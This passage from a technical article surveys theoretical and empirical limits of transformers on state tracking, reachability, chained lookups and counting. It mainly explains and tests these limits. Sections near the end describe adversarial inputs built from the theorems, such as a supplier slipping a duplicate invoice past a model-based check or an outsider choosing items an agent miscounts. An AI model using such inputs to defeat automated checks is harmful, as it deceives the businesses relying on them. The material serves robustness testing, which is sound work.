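Anna ends up in room 4. If steps 1 and 2 trade places, she ends up in room 3, so counting how often each swap occurs cannot give the answer. There are 120 possible arrangements, and an ordinary program can track the current one with seven bits of memory.

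The task can also be done in parallel. Steps 1 and 2 combine into a single rearrangement of the rooms, as do steps 3 and 4, and steps 5 and 6. Each round of combining neighbours halves the number of steps, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. This puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates that read two inputs each.

Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements of five objects S5. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking a sequence of these rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1, because every other problem in the class can be rewritten as such a sequence. If TC0 circuits could track S5, they could therefore solve all of NC1, but most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1. If they are right, a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision cannot track five rooms through arbitrarily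 long logs, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains.

The argument fails with four rooms. The rearrangements of up to four objects form solvable groups, which break down into a few stages that each resemble counting with wrap-around, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for these groups. The breakdown first becomes impossible with five objects, so the theory predicts a boundary between four rooms and five, which someone testing by trial and error would have no reason to look for.

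*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that less artificial tasks can also contain the S5 problem, including following chess moves, evaluating code and tracking entities in a story. The same limit applies to state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements of objects to study state tracking in general, because other tasks in this family can be converted into them.

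None of this gives a length at which a real model should fail. Suppose a transformer used two layers for each round of the halving method. With 40 layers it could then handle 2²⁰ swaps, or about a million, so the theorem allows a network that never fails on any log it is likely to see. If a 40-layer model fails after 50 swaps, the more likely reason is that it didn't learn the halving method in training. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that models learn shortcuts that work at the lengths in their training data and fail at longer ones. It also reports that some models struggle with long logs even when they can write out their reasoning. On five documents with 1,000 room swaps each, three of ten models got all five documents right, and five models got at most one right.

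### Finding a route

Graph reachability is the problem of deciding, from a list of one-way connections, whether there is a route from one place to another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) argues, by counting memory, that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve it.

A program that computes one attention layer has to loop over the positions and keep a running total. For a million tokens, a loop counter takes 20 bits. The second layer uses vectors from the first, which the program can recompute one at a time as needed instead of storing them all. This is extremely slow, but for any fixed number of layers the memory stays proportional to log *N*, where *N* is the input length. The problems that a program can solve with this little memory form the class L.

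Reachability is one of the hardest problems in NL, the class for programs that have equally little memory but can also make lucky guesses. Such a program guesses the next connection at each junction and only has to remember where it is. Unless L equals NL, no transformer with a fixed number of layers solves reachability on all inputs. The same holds for 2-SAT, which asks whether a set of either-or constraints can all be true. Working out the output of a given circuit is harder still, and such transformers can't do it unless L equals P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time.

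Peng and colleagues also estimate that the obstacle appears only when the chain of steps is longer than about log *N*, because logarithmic memory is enough for shorter chains. With 1,000 connections, that means a route of more than about ten steps, though the exact constant factor is unknown.

All of these results depend on unproved conjectures. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but still open, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Wide belief is weaker evidence than it used to be, because OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine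 in my kitchen*. In November they each settled an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question by proving that VP differs from VNP, as most theorists had expected. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument about five rooms would fail. Transformers might still be unable to do the task, since TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute, but there would be no proof of it.

### Four other theories of what is hard

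Besides the circuit classes and sensitivity, Altabaa and colleagues compare four theories of what a transformer can do in a single forward pass.

**Star-free languages.** Regular languages are those that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The star-free languages are the regular languages that need no periodic counting, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, so PARITY is not one of them. An example of a star-free rule is "no login after the account was closed". Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that transformers with hard attention that looks only backwards recognise exactly the star-free languages. This gives both an upper and a lower bound, but only for hard attention, which deployed models do not use.

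**C-RASP** is a small programming language whose basic operation counts how many positions so far have some property. To check that brackets balance, a C-RASP program counts opening and closing brackets up to each position, then tests that the totals agree at the end and that closing brackets never outnumbered opening ones. Such programs compile into transformers with soft attention. If a head's queries and keys are all zero, it attends evenly to all positions so far and so computes the share that have the property. *Transformers with softmax attention* uses this construction for a very similar counting logic. Comparing two counts gives a signal of only about 1/*i* at position *i*, which layer normalisation then enlarges to full size.

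C-RASP gives a lower bound on what transformers can compute. If a C-RASP program exists for a task, so does a transformer, but a transformer may exist even when no program does. For example, C-RASP cannot efficiently look up an item by its content, which attention does well. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for a lookup with *m*-bit keys, a C-RASP program needs a size of order $2^m/m$, while a single attention head needs a width of order *m*. With 20-bit keys, $2^m/m$ is about 52,000.

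In the **massively parallel computation (MPC)** model, many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, each machine can compute any function of the data it holds and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. An MPC protocol can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers, so MPC gives an upper bound on what transformers can compute. The bound is loose because the machines' own computing power is unlimited. A transformer can also simulate MPC, but only if its feed-forward networks can compute any function.

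The **bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO)** model cuts the text in two at an arbitrary point. The task must then be solved from the later part, a short summary of the earlier part, and a few tokens from the earlier part, selected using the later part. A task is easy if a fixed number of summary bits and selected tokens is enough wherever the cut falls and however long the text is. BAPO is a proposal about what limits transformers, and nobody has proved any relation between the two.

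The theories disagree about simple tasks. In the table, an asterisk marks verdicts that depend on a conjecture.

| Theory | Relation to transformers | MAJORITY | Five rooms | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | exact, for backward-looking hard attention | hard | hard | hard |
| AC0 | upper bound, for hard attention | hard | hard | hard |
| TC0 | upper bound, for soft attention | not ruled out | hard* | hard* |
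| C-RASP | lower bound, for soft attention | easy | no program | no program* |
| MPC | upper bound, for soft attention | not ruled out | not ruled out | hard* |
| BAPO | none proved | hard | easy | hard |

If each line of the log either swaps rooms 1 and 2 or changes nothing, tracking the five rooms is the same problem as PARITY, so any theory that excludes PARITY also excludes the room task. MPC with a constant number of rounds can solve everything in NC1, including the room task. The task is easy under BAPO because the arrangement after the earlier part of the log can be passed on in seven bits. MAJORITY is hard under BAPO because the count that has to be passed on grows with the length of the text.

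*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a limit on how much information flows from earlier to later text, though for a different model: an idealised transformer whose position encodings are either periodic or only look a limited distance back. For an input of 2*N* symbols, everything this transformer computes in the second half depends on the first half through only about *C* log *N* bits, where *C* does not grow with the input. It therefore cannot check whether two long lists are identical, since that takes a number of bits proportional to *N*.

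### Lookups that depend on lookups

Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough. The position that holds "John" can search for sentences about John, but it does not yet have the name Helen to search for.

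Their proof models the layer as communication between three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the name John and must give the answer. A head's output at John's position is a weighted sum over all tokens divided by the sum of the weights, so Faye can compute her own tokens' part of both sums and send it to Xavier. This takes *d* numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, each with *p* bits. With *H* heads, Xavier receives *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits about the professions.

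A table that gives each of *n* people one of *n* professions has $n^n$ possible versions, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer bits than that, two different tables must produce the same message. These tables differ for at least one person, and if John's mother is that person, Xavier gets the answer wrong for one of the two tables. For random tables and questions, the chance of an error is at least

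$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

Unlike most formulas in the field, this one has no unknown constants. For a layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, Xavier receives 66,048 bits, and the theorem implies errors only once the table lists about 5,300 people. At 10,000 people the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. The guaranteed error rate never exceeds a third.

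But real models have dozens of layers, and two are enough in principle, one to find Helen and one to find her profession. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models have the same weakness. They give examples, which they call anecdotal, of language models failing on much shorter lists.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers without relying on a conjecture. In their task each lookup uses the result of the previous one together with a piece of the question. For every *L*, there is a version with *L* composed lookups that a small decoder with *L* + 1 layers can do and one with *L* layers cannot. The *L*-layer decoder fails whenever

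$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where *n* is now the length of the prompt.

The order of the text makes the task hard. The table needed for the last lookup comes first in the prompt, and the question comes at the end. A decoder attends only backwards, so while it processes the early tables it has no information about which entries will matter. The proof shows, layer by layer, that a large set of early tables send exactly the same messages to the later text. After *L* layers, some of the tables that are still indistinguishable from the final position differ in the entry needed to answer the question. An encoder can also attend forwards and needs only about log *L* layers. Chen and colleagues use the decoder's one-way flow of information to avoid the obstacle in circuit complexity that Hahn described for encoders.

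For the layer in the previous example, *Hdp* is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. Even a one-layer model would need a prompt of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, roughly 10⁷⁷, for the theorem to apply. For a two-layer model, the required number of tokens has more than 1,200 digits. So no physically possible prompt is long enough for the theorem to guarantee a failure. A tester can still borrow the theorem's idea of putting the table for the last lookup first, and check whether accuracy improves when the order of the tables is reversed.

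### Which logs and tables to try

For chains of updates, the input family is a log of *n* swaps among five rooms, where *n* is adjustable. One control uses the same log with four rooms. If a model does equally badly on both, the boundary between TC0 and NC1 is not the reason. A second control replaces swaps with plain assignments, such as "the status is now *approved*". Only the last assignment affects the answer, which makes this a star-free task. Many business records work this way, so an attacker would have to find software that handles swaps, rotations or shuffles, such as a duty roster or code that exchanges the values of variables.

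For lookups, the family is a set of *k* tables in which each answer is the key to the next table, and the control is a single lookup in the same text. For reachability, the tester can shuffle together the connections of two separate long chains and ask whether the start of one leads to the end of the same chain or the end of the other. The control question is whether two places are directly connected.

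These families need careful construction because the theorems concern worst cases, and typical members can be much easier. In a random graph, almost every pair of places has a route between them if there are many connections, and almost none does if there are very few. A model can therefore score well on either kind of graph without tracing a route, by always giving the more common answer for that kind. Realistic tables are easier too, because the bound for a single layer assumes that all *n* professions are equally likely. If 10,000 people had only four professions between them, the table would hold at most 20,000 bits, which is less than the 66,048 that the example layer can pass on, so the theorem would not rule anything out.

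Permutation tracking is an exception, because anyone can disguise a hard sequence as a random one by adding a random rearrangement of the rooms after each step, undoing it just before the next step, and merging these additions into the steps. Each step then looks completely random, but whoever chose the rearrangements can still recover the original answer. A circuit that got most random sequences right could therefore solve any sequence by solving many disguised copies and taking the most common recovered answer. So if constant-depth circuits cannot track five rooms on every long log, they cannot get most long random logs right either, as long as each step can rearrange all five rooms at once.

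## When does counting break down?

Room swaps and chained lookups are hard because each step depends on the one before. Counting has no such chain, since the items can come in any order and attention combines all positions at once. The difficulty depends on the question. To say whether *a* occurs more often than *b* in the list *a a b b a c c d a*, the model only has to compare two counts (MAJORITY is the version with two symbols). To say how many times *a* occurs, it has to produce a number. To say how often the most frequent symbol occurs, without being told which symbol that is, it has to count all four.

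### From a share to a whole number

A head that attends evenly to the nine items computes an average, which gives *a*'s share of the list as 4/9 and *b*'s as 2/9. These shares are enough to tell which item is more common but not how many times each appears, because writing the list out twice doubles every count and leaves every share the same. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of duplication to show that a transformer with no information about position cannot count.

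A marker that occurs exactly once, at the end of the list, can supply the missing length. With the marker, the list has ten tokens. The marker's share is 1/10 and the share of *a* is 4/10. Dividing 4/10 by 1/10 gives 4, the count of *a*.

A language model must also write the number down. The last digit of a count shows whether the count is odd, so a model that always wrote the exact number of ones in a string would also solve PARITY. The limits on PARITY therefore apply to written counts, but not to comparisons. Yehudai and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by letting the network give its count as a number inside a vector, which only has to be approximately right. If the correct count is 4, any value closer to 4 than to 3 or 5 is accepted.

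### More symbols than dimensions

Let *d* be the length of the model's vectors and *m* the number of different symbols. If *d* is at least *m*, each symbol can have its own coordinate, so that *a* is (1, 0, 0, 0), *b* is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Attention that weights every position equally then produces (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and multiplying by the text's length gives all four counts. To report one count, the feed-forward network keeps that symbol's coordinate and sets the others to zero. Yehudai and colleagues proved that this one-layer design, which they call the histogram solution, works for texts of any length.

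If there are fewer coordinates than symbols, the vectors have to overlap. Suppose there are two coordinates, with *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 1) and *c* at (0.6, 0.8). The vectors for a text with two *a*'s and ten *c*'s add up to (8, 8), so a model that uses the first coordinate to count *a*'s gets eight instead of two.

Language models are in this position. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but vectors of only 4,096 numbers. Once *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of symbols must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ (in the example, *a* and *c* overlap by 0.6). For *d* = 4,096 that is about 0.011, so 1,000 copies of one symbol in the pair shift the histogram's count of the other by about 11. A text can exploit this using only those two symbols. The error is largest when the text repeats a single overlapping symbol, because overlaps with many different symbols vary in sign and tend to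 cancel.

A different design can count one symbol even when *d* is much smaller than *m*. The last position holds the symbol to be counted and gives a high score only to copies of that symbol. If there are *c* copies, each gets a weight of about 1/*c*, and the feed-forward network converts 1/*c* to *c*. As with FIRST, the scores must grow with log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text.

The feed-forward network in this design needs only around $\sqrt{n}$ units to handle counts up to $n$. Yehudai and colleagues state that it must be about as wide as the text is long, which would make it impractical for long texts. But the network approximates the curve with straight segments, roughly one per unit, and near a count of 10,000, one segment stays within about 0.5 of the right answer for some 200 consecutive counts. Counts up to a million therefore need about 1,000 units, and large models have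 more than that in every layer. Precision is a tighter limit, because a single half-precision number cannot separate neighbouring counts above about 2,000.

#### Finding the most frequent symbol

For the most frequent symbol, Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on one-layer transformers with the same kind of communication argument that Peng and colleagues used for lookups. Alice and Bob each write a list of *n* codes, with no repeats within either list. If the lists share a code, the most frequent code in the combined text occurs twice. Otherwise every code occurs once. A transformer that finds the highest count therefore also determines whether the lists overlap, and a classic theorem says that Alice and Bob must exchange at least *n* bits to be sure of that. A layer with *h* heads and *p* bits per number passes on only about *dhp* bits, so it can succeed only if

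$$dhp \ge \Omega(\min\{m, n\})$$

where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". The paper presents *d* = *m* as a sharp threshold, but this bound limits the product of width, heads and precision. For the layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each from the lookup example, Alice can send Bob 66,048 bits. The proof rules out that layer only when each list is longer than 66,048 codes, and it needs about 198,000 different symbols to build such lists. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it rules out nothing, even for a single layer.

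The communication argument does not extend to deeper models, so for those Yehudai and colleagues bound the sensitivity of the network. When many symbols share a small space, two of them must have nearly the same vector. A text that consists only of the first symbol then looks almost the same as a text that is half one and half the other, although the highest count in the second text is only half as large. The network has to magnify the difference. If *K* is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it, and no vector is longer than *R*, their proof gives

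$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(m^{1/d}-1\right)}{2\sqrt{2}\,R}$$

The required *K* rises with text length and vocabulary size and falls with width. But with *d* = 4,096, *m* = 32,000, *R* = 1 and a text of 100,000 tokens, *K* only has to be 0.28, which is a very weak requirement. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of exact counting over large vocabularies as practically unlearnable.

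### What happened in training

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with vectors of *d* = 16, 32 or 64 numbers on texts of 50 to 200 symbols, drawn from a set of 16 to 512 different symbols. They divided each model's average error by the expected count, so that small counts would not make the error look small. The error rose steadily with the number of different symbols. Once that number was well above *d*, the models did no better than guessing the average. Wider vectors, more layers and more heads all delayed the rise in error.

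Crowding would lead to a decline like this, but the decline was gradual, with no sharp break at *d* = *m*. The sensitivity bound does not explain it either, since for *d* = 16, *m* = 512 and *n* = 100, it requires a *K* of only about 1.7 if *R* is 1. Every model was trained for the same 3,000 steps, so larger vocabularies may have needed more training. In another test, models trained on 32 symbols and texts of length 50 failed as soon as the texts got longer. The histogram solution has no limit on length, so these models had learned something else.

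The same paper tests small versions of four pretrained language models, Phi 3.5, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, with 2 to 4 billion weights each. Each model saw a list of 5 to 30 numbers, along with its length, and had to say immediately how often one number appeared. Errors grew with list length in all four models. Qwen and Phi, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic data, did much better than the other two. But the lists contained only 2, 4 or 8 different numbers, and these models' vectors have thousands of coordinates, so the models miscounted far below the supposed threshold.

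### Why a positive theorem also holds

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that soft attention can check every semialgebraic condition on counts, meaning any combination of inequalities between polynomials in the counts, joined by "and", "or" and "not". C-RASP programs can only check linear inequalities, such as "twice as many *a*'s as *b*'s".

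The construction multiplies counts by averaging repeatedly. Suppose a text has three *a*'s, eight *b*'s and one end marker, and the task is to check whether the square of the number of *a*'s exceeds the number of *b*'s.

1. Even attention gives the share of *a*, which is 3/12, and writes it at every position.
2. The feed-forward network keeps this value at positions that hold an *a* and replaces it with zero everywhere else.
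3. A second round of even attention averages the result over all 12 positions, which gives 3/12 × 3/12, or 9/144.
4. The same steps multiply the share of *b* by the share of the marker, which gives 8/12 × 1/12, or 8/144.
5. The first result is larger, so the answer is yes.

No position encoding is necessary, because the marker supplies the length. The margin in this example is 1/144. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it can be about one in a million, and a condition of higher degree makes it even smaller. The theorem only requires the sign to be right, so the confidence problem from PARITY can also occur here.

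Both papers can be right because they hold different things fixed. Sälzer and colleagues first fix the set of symbols and the condition to check, then build a network for that condition in which every symbol has its own coordinate, so the width is at least the number of symbols. Yehudai and colleagues fix the width and let the number of symbols grow. For example, "some symbol occurs more than five times" is a semialgebraic condition, so one network can check it for 26 letters and another for 50,000 product codes, but this construction makes the second network vastly wider. The network Sälzer and colleagues build also only has to answer yes or no, not output the count. Their result does not cover every yes-or-no condition on counts, since "the count is odd" is not semialgebraic.

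Sälzer and colleagues successfully trained models to compare the number of *b*'s in a string with powers of the number of *a*'s, up to the fifth power. After training on strings of up to 500 letters, the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings in that range and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. Crowding cannot occur in these strings because they contain only two symbols.

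### How well current models count

In the easiest counting task, the model gives the length of a list and does not have to tell the items apart. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven open-weight models on lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, average accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer models make few mistakes on lists this short. *The Position Curve* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion weights and 100% at 9 billion.

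Several of the older models often gave a nearby even number when the true length was odd. In one set of tests, Qwen 2.5 32B got every ten-item list right but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. When the seven models were wrong, a simple linear formula applied to their internal vectors still recovered the true length 85% to 96% of the time. The models had gathered the count but lost it while producing the written answer. This is consistent with the fact that writing an exact count is at least as hard as PARITY, but no theorem predicts trouble at eleven items.

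Longer lists still cause errors, and the kind of item matters. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) had four models count the items in lists of distinct addresses, chemicals, cities, names, phone numbers or emojis. OpenAI's o3 was about 41 percentage points more accurate on its best kind of item than on its worst. The theory of *d* and *m* does not predict this difference, since a list's length does not depend on what is in it.

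Counting one kind of item among others is closer to the task in the theorems. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested six open-weight models on counting a target scattered among distractors. The models' accuracy was only 10% to 48%, at counts they handled reliably when all the items were identical.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) came closest to testing many counts at once, though with models that are now old. The models had to count how often each of one, three or six words appeared in the same paragraph. On the longer paragraphs, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 100% for one word to 50% for three and 30% for six. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text before answering, stayed at 95% for six words but dropped below 40% for three or more words once paragraphs reached a size of 2,000. Success rates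 fall partly because each extra word adds another chance to make a mistake.

Models show similar failures on realistic documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes business questions such as how many contracts expire this quarter. On questions that combine information from several documents, Qwen3-Next-80B's score fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000. In *Oolong* (2025), Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues asked models to sort the entries in a long text into categories and answer questions such as which category was most common. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, and the difficulty came from finding and combining the entries, not labelling them. On the same benchmark, *LCM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 20 on the longest inputs without an agent's tools.

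Oolong's synthetic tasks have at most ten categories each, far fewer than the width of any of these models. The models fail because there are too many entries to count. None of these experiments raised the number of distinct items above a large model's width while keeping the text length fixed, so the prediction about *d* and *m* remains untested on large models.

#### The part played by tokenisation

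A common explanation for miscounted letters is that the model receives tokens rather than individual letters. A tokeniser may turn "strawberry" into two or three tokens, and a token's vector need not record which letters the token contains. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this on GPT-4o mini by asking for the number of *a*'s in strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. They either ran the letters together or added quotation marks and commas so that each letter became its own token.

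| String | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, run together | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| 10–20 letters, one token each | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, run together | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 letters, one token each | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters helped greatly when the model wrote out its steps, but made almost no difference on the longer strings when it had to answer at once, so something other than tokenisation was limiting its accuracy there. *CharBench* (2025) also found that accuracy in counting letters depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser had split the word.

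Tokenisation causes errors when the things to be counted are hidden inside tokens, but it is a poor explanation for miscounted lists, because the tokens show where each item begins and ends. Ait Hou and colleagues compared lists of common words with lists of random strings, and all seven models did better on the random strings, even though these used about four times as many tokens per item. Ríos-García and colleagues equalised the number of tokens across different kinds of item, and gaps of more than 25 points between the kinds remained in every model.

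### Lists with many different items

The adversarial inputs that follow from the theorems are texts with many distinct items, where the answer depends on an exact count. In the sharpest version, which comes from the communication proof, the text contains two lists of *n* codes that share either one code or none, and the model must say whether any code appears twice. As a control, the tester can ask whether a named code is in the text, since a single attention head can search for a known item. To check whether variety itself causes the failure, the tester should keep the text's length and the target's count fixed and vary only the number of distinct items in the rest. Clear separators between items reduce the risk that tokenisation spoils the comparison.

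Checking for duplicate invoices has exactly this form. Suppose a company asks a model whether any invoice in a monthly batch appears twice, and a supplier submits the same one twice among hundreds of others. The supplier chooses the invoice numbers and the size of the batch, and gains if the model misses the repeat. A few lines of code would catch it, so the company is vulnerable only if it relies on the model for this check.

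In the nearest experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues simulated a service that accepts a list only with its correct length, a check that real systems use to detect incomplete requests. Their agents had a tool for running Python code and instructions to count with it. The agents were more accurate than the models on their own, but their accuracy also differed more between kinds of item. An outsider who supplies the items could get the whole batch rejected by choosing a kind that the agent tends to miscount. The attack could be untargeted, because any wrong count would lead to rejection. However, the researchers drew the items at random and did not test an attacker who chooses them.

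## When do different prompts become indistinguishable to a model?

If two prompts produce almost the same vector at the final position after the last layer, the model will almost always answer them the same way, even when their right answers differ. The model computes its answer from that vector, so an earlier detail can affect the answer only by changing the vector. For example, a supplier who submits the same invoice twice succeeds if the model gives the batch the same verdict it would have given without the repeat.

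### One more copy of the last token

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that some pairs of prompts become nearly indistinguishable to a model as they get longer, an effect they called representational collapse. Their theorem compares a text of *n* tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token, such as a string of 50 ones and a string of 51. As *n* grows, the final vectors for the two texts become arbitrarily close.

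Both texts end in the same token, so their final positions start with the same vector. Each layer adds to each vector a weighted average of everything before that position. The averages differ because the longer text has an extra token and its other weights are a little smaller to compensate. Both differences shrink as the text grows, so the two positions enter the next layer with nearly equal vectors, and the same reasoning applies there.

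With even attention, the size of the difference is easy to work out. If the average over the shorter text is *m* and the last token's vector is *v*, one more copy moves the average by

$$\frac{v-m}{n+1}$$

When most of the text is already that token, *m* is close to *v* and the change is even smaller. The change is zero in a string made only of ones, because averaging more copies of the same vector gives the same vector. The model can then distinguish 50 ones from 51 only by using information about position and the surrounding instructions.

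The theorem assumes that information about position fades to nothing as tokens get further apart. The theorem needs this assumption because the extra token moves the final position one step further from everything before it, and if that step affected the model's computation, the two texts could be distinguishable. RoPE's positional information does not fade this way, because each extra step rotates the vectors by the same additional angle at any distance. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) object in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that no standard application of language models satisfies the assumption.

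Barbero and colleagues found that different prompts can produce nearly the same final vector in Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model that uses RoPE. They asked it how many ones a string contained and compared the final vectors for strings that differed by a single 1 at the end. The difference shrank as the strings grew longer. For strings made only of ones, it came close to the limit of the computer's precision at about 50 tokens. It shrank more slowly for strings of random digits. When the task was to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

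### When rounding removes the difference

In exact arithmetic, two vectors can keep getting closer without ever becoming equal. But computers round numbers, and language models often use bf16, a 16-bit number format. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are $2^{-8}$, or 1/256, apart. Once *n* exceeds 256, a change of 1/*n* is smaller than this gap, so rounding can remove it.

Suppose a model stores the share of ones in a string as a single bf16 number. In a 100-bit string, 74 ones and 75 ones give different stored numbers. In a 300-bit string, the shares for 221 and 222 ones both round to 189/256. In a 10,000-bit string, the shares for all counts from 7,364 to 7,402 round to that number.

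If every entry of the final vector rounds to the same number for *n* ones and for *n* + 1, the model must report the same count for both, so at least one answer is wrong. Barbero and colleagues use this argument to derive an impossibility result for counting. They also warn that quantisation, which runs a model at lower precision to save time, should cause the failure at shorter lengths.

In this example, 256 is only the length at which a single number storing the share of ones becomes too imprecise to reflect every one-token change, not a threshold at which models fail. A model would lose much less information if it stored how far the share lies above or below 0.74, because the steps in bf16 get finer towards zero. It could also spread the information over the thousands of numbers in each vector.

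### Copying and counting with Gemini 1.5

Barbero and colleagues motivated their theory with tests on Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model in 2024 that newer versions have since replaced. In the copying test, the model had to report either the last symbol of a row of ones that ended in a zero or the first symbol of a row of ones that began with a zero, so the right answer was always zero. It did much better with the first symbol. When asked for the last, it began to answer "one" when the row was only about 300 symbols long. It improved when the prompt warned that the answer was not necessarily a one, and also when the row alternated between ones and zeros.

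The collapse theorem does not cover this test, because the zero is not an extra copy of the token before it. Barbero and colleagues instead explain the result by over-squashing, a term from research on neural networks that operate on graphs. Information from a token can reach the final position along many paths. At each layer, a path either stays at its current position or moves to a later one. With five tokens and three layers, 15 paths lead from the first token to the final position, but only one leads there from the last token. Their theorem limits a token's influence on the final vector to a constant times the sum, over all these paths, of the product of the attention weights along each path. Under further assumptions, the output depends only on the first token as the number of layers approaches infinity.

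This only weakly supports the claim that models have more trouble reading from the end of a text. The theorem sets an upper limit, so more paths allow a token more influence but do not guarantee it. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although a model computes them from the input. Other researchers had found that models retrieve facts best from the start and the end of a text. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models do well at the end because training teaches them to favour recent tokens. Since this effect opposes the one in the theorem, their explanation fits a model whether it reads the end of a text well or badly.

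Barbero and colleagues tested counting with four tasks: adding up a row of ones, counting the ones in a row of ones, counting the ones in a random string with about 70% ones, and counting a word in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, and by far the most common answer was 100. The model therefore looked more accurate on the first two tasks near a length of 100, where that answer was nearly right. It showed no such improvement on the random strings, where the right answer at that length was about 70. Barbero and colleagues concluded that the model was estimating instead of counting. Collapse can explain why neighbouring lengths got the same answer, but a preference for common round numbers, learned in training, better explains why that answer was 100.

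### A small share of changed tokens

Pasten and colleagues proved a more general result that does not need position information to fade. Take any decoder whose position encoding stays within fixed bounds, as both the original sine and cosine encoding and RoPE do. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two prompts

- have the same length,
- end in the same token, and
- differ in at most a share δ of their positions,

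then no token's probability differs between them by more than ε. They call this continuity. The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompts. If δ were 1%, a change of 10 tokens in 1,000 would be too small to matter, and so would a change of 1,000 tokens in 100,000.

Hahn's lemma on the shrinking influence of one symbol covered encoders. Decoders are harder because early tokens have more influence in them. Suppose someone changes 10 of 1,000 tokens, all at the beginning. At position 20, half of what the model has read so far is different, and the vector there may change completely. By position 500, the changed tokens make up only 2% of the text so far. The proof for decoders allows the vectors at early positions to change by any amount and shows that the rest stay close to their original values. When a later layer averages over all positions, the disturbed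 ones are again a small share. The prompts need to end in the same token because the final position must start out unchanged.

The theorem gives no value for δ, but a single attention head shows how small it may have to be. If the other tokens all have the same attention score and a changed token scores 10 points higher, the changed token receives more than 1% of the weight in any text shorter than about 2.2 million tokens. One token can therefore affect a model's output even in a long document if the model gives it enough attention. The guarantee applies only when the changed tokens are so few that even the strongest possible attention to them would make no difference.

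To test continuity, Pasten and colleagues gave models a string of 190 zeros to continue. They then changed randomly chosen zeros, but never the last one, to ones. They tested 100 random versions for each number of changes. Every model still predicted 0 every time with one change, and nearly every model did with nine. These results agree with the theorem but do not reveal a failure, because even a model that read every symbol perfectly could sensibly guess 0 after a string that is 95% zeros.

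Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none. The over-squashing account of the copying test would suggest the opposite, so a tester cannot rely on that account to decide where to put the symbol that matters.

Replacing ordinary attention with attention scaled by log *n* made the models' answers change much more often. This also fits the theory, because log *n* grows without bound and the theorem therefore doesn't cover the scaled version. But the models were trained without this scaling, which makes every attention score roughly five times larger at about 190 tokens, so some of the extra changes may come from damage to the models.

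### Patterns that exclude each other

Continuity affects which infinite sequences a model can learn. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns such a sequence if, from some length onwards, it always ranks the correct next symbol first, with a lead of at least some fixed positive amount, however small.

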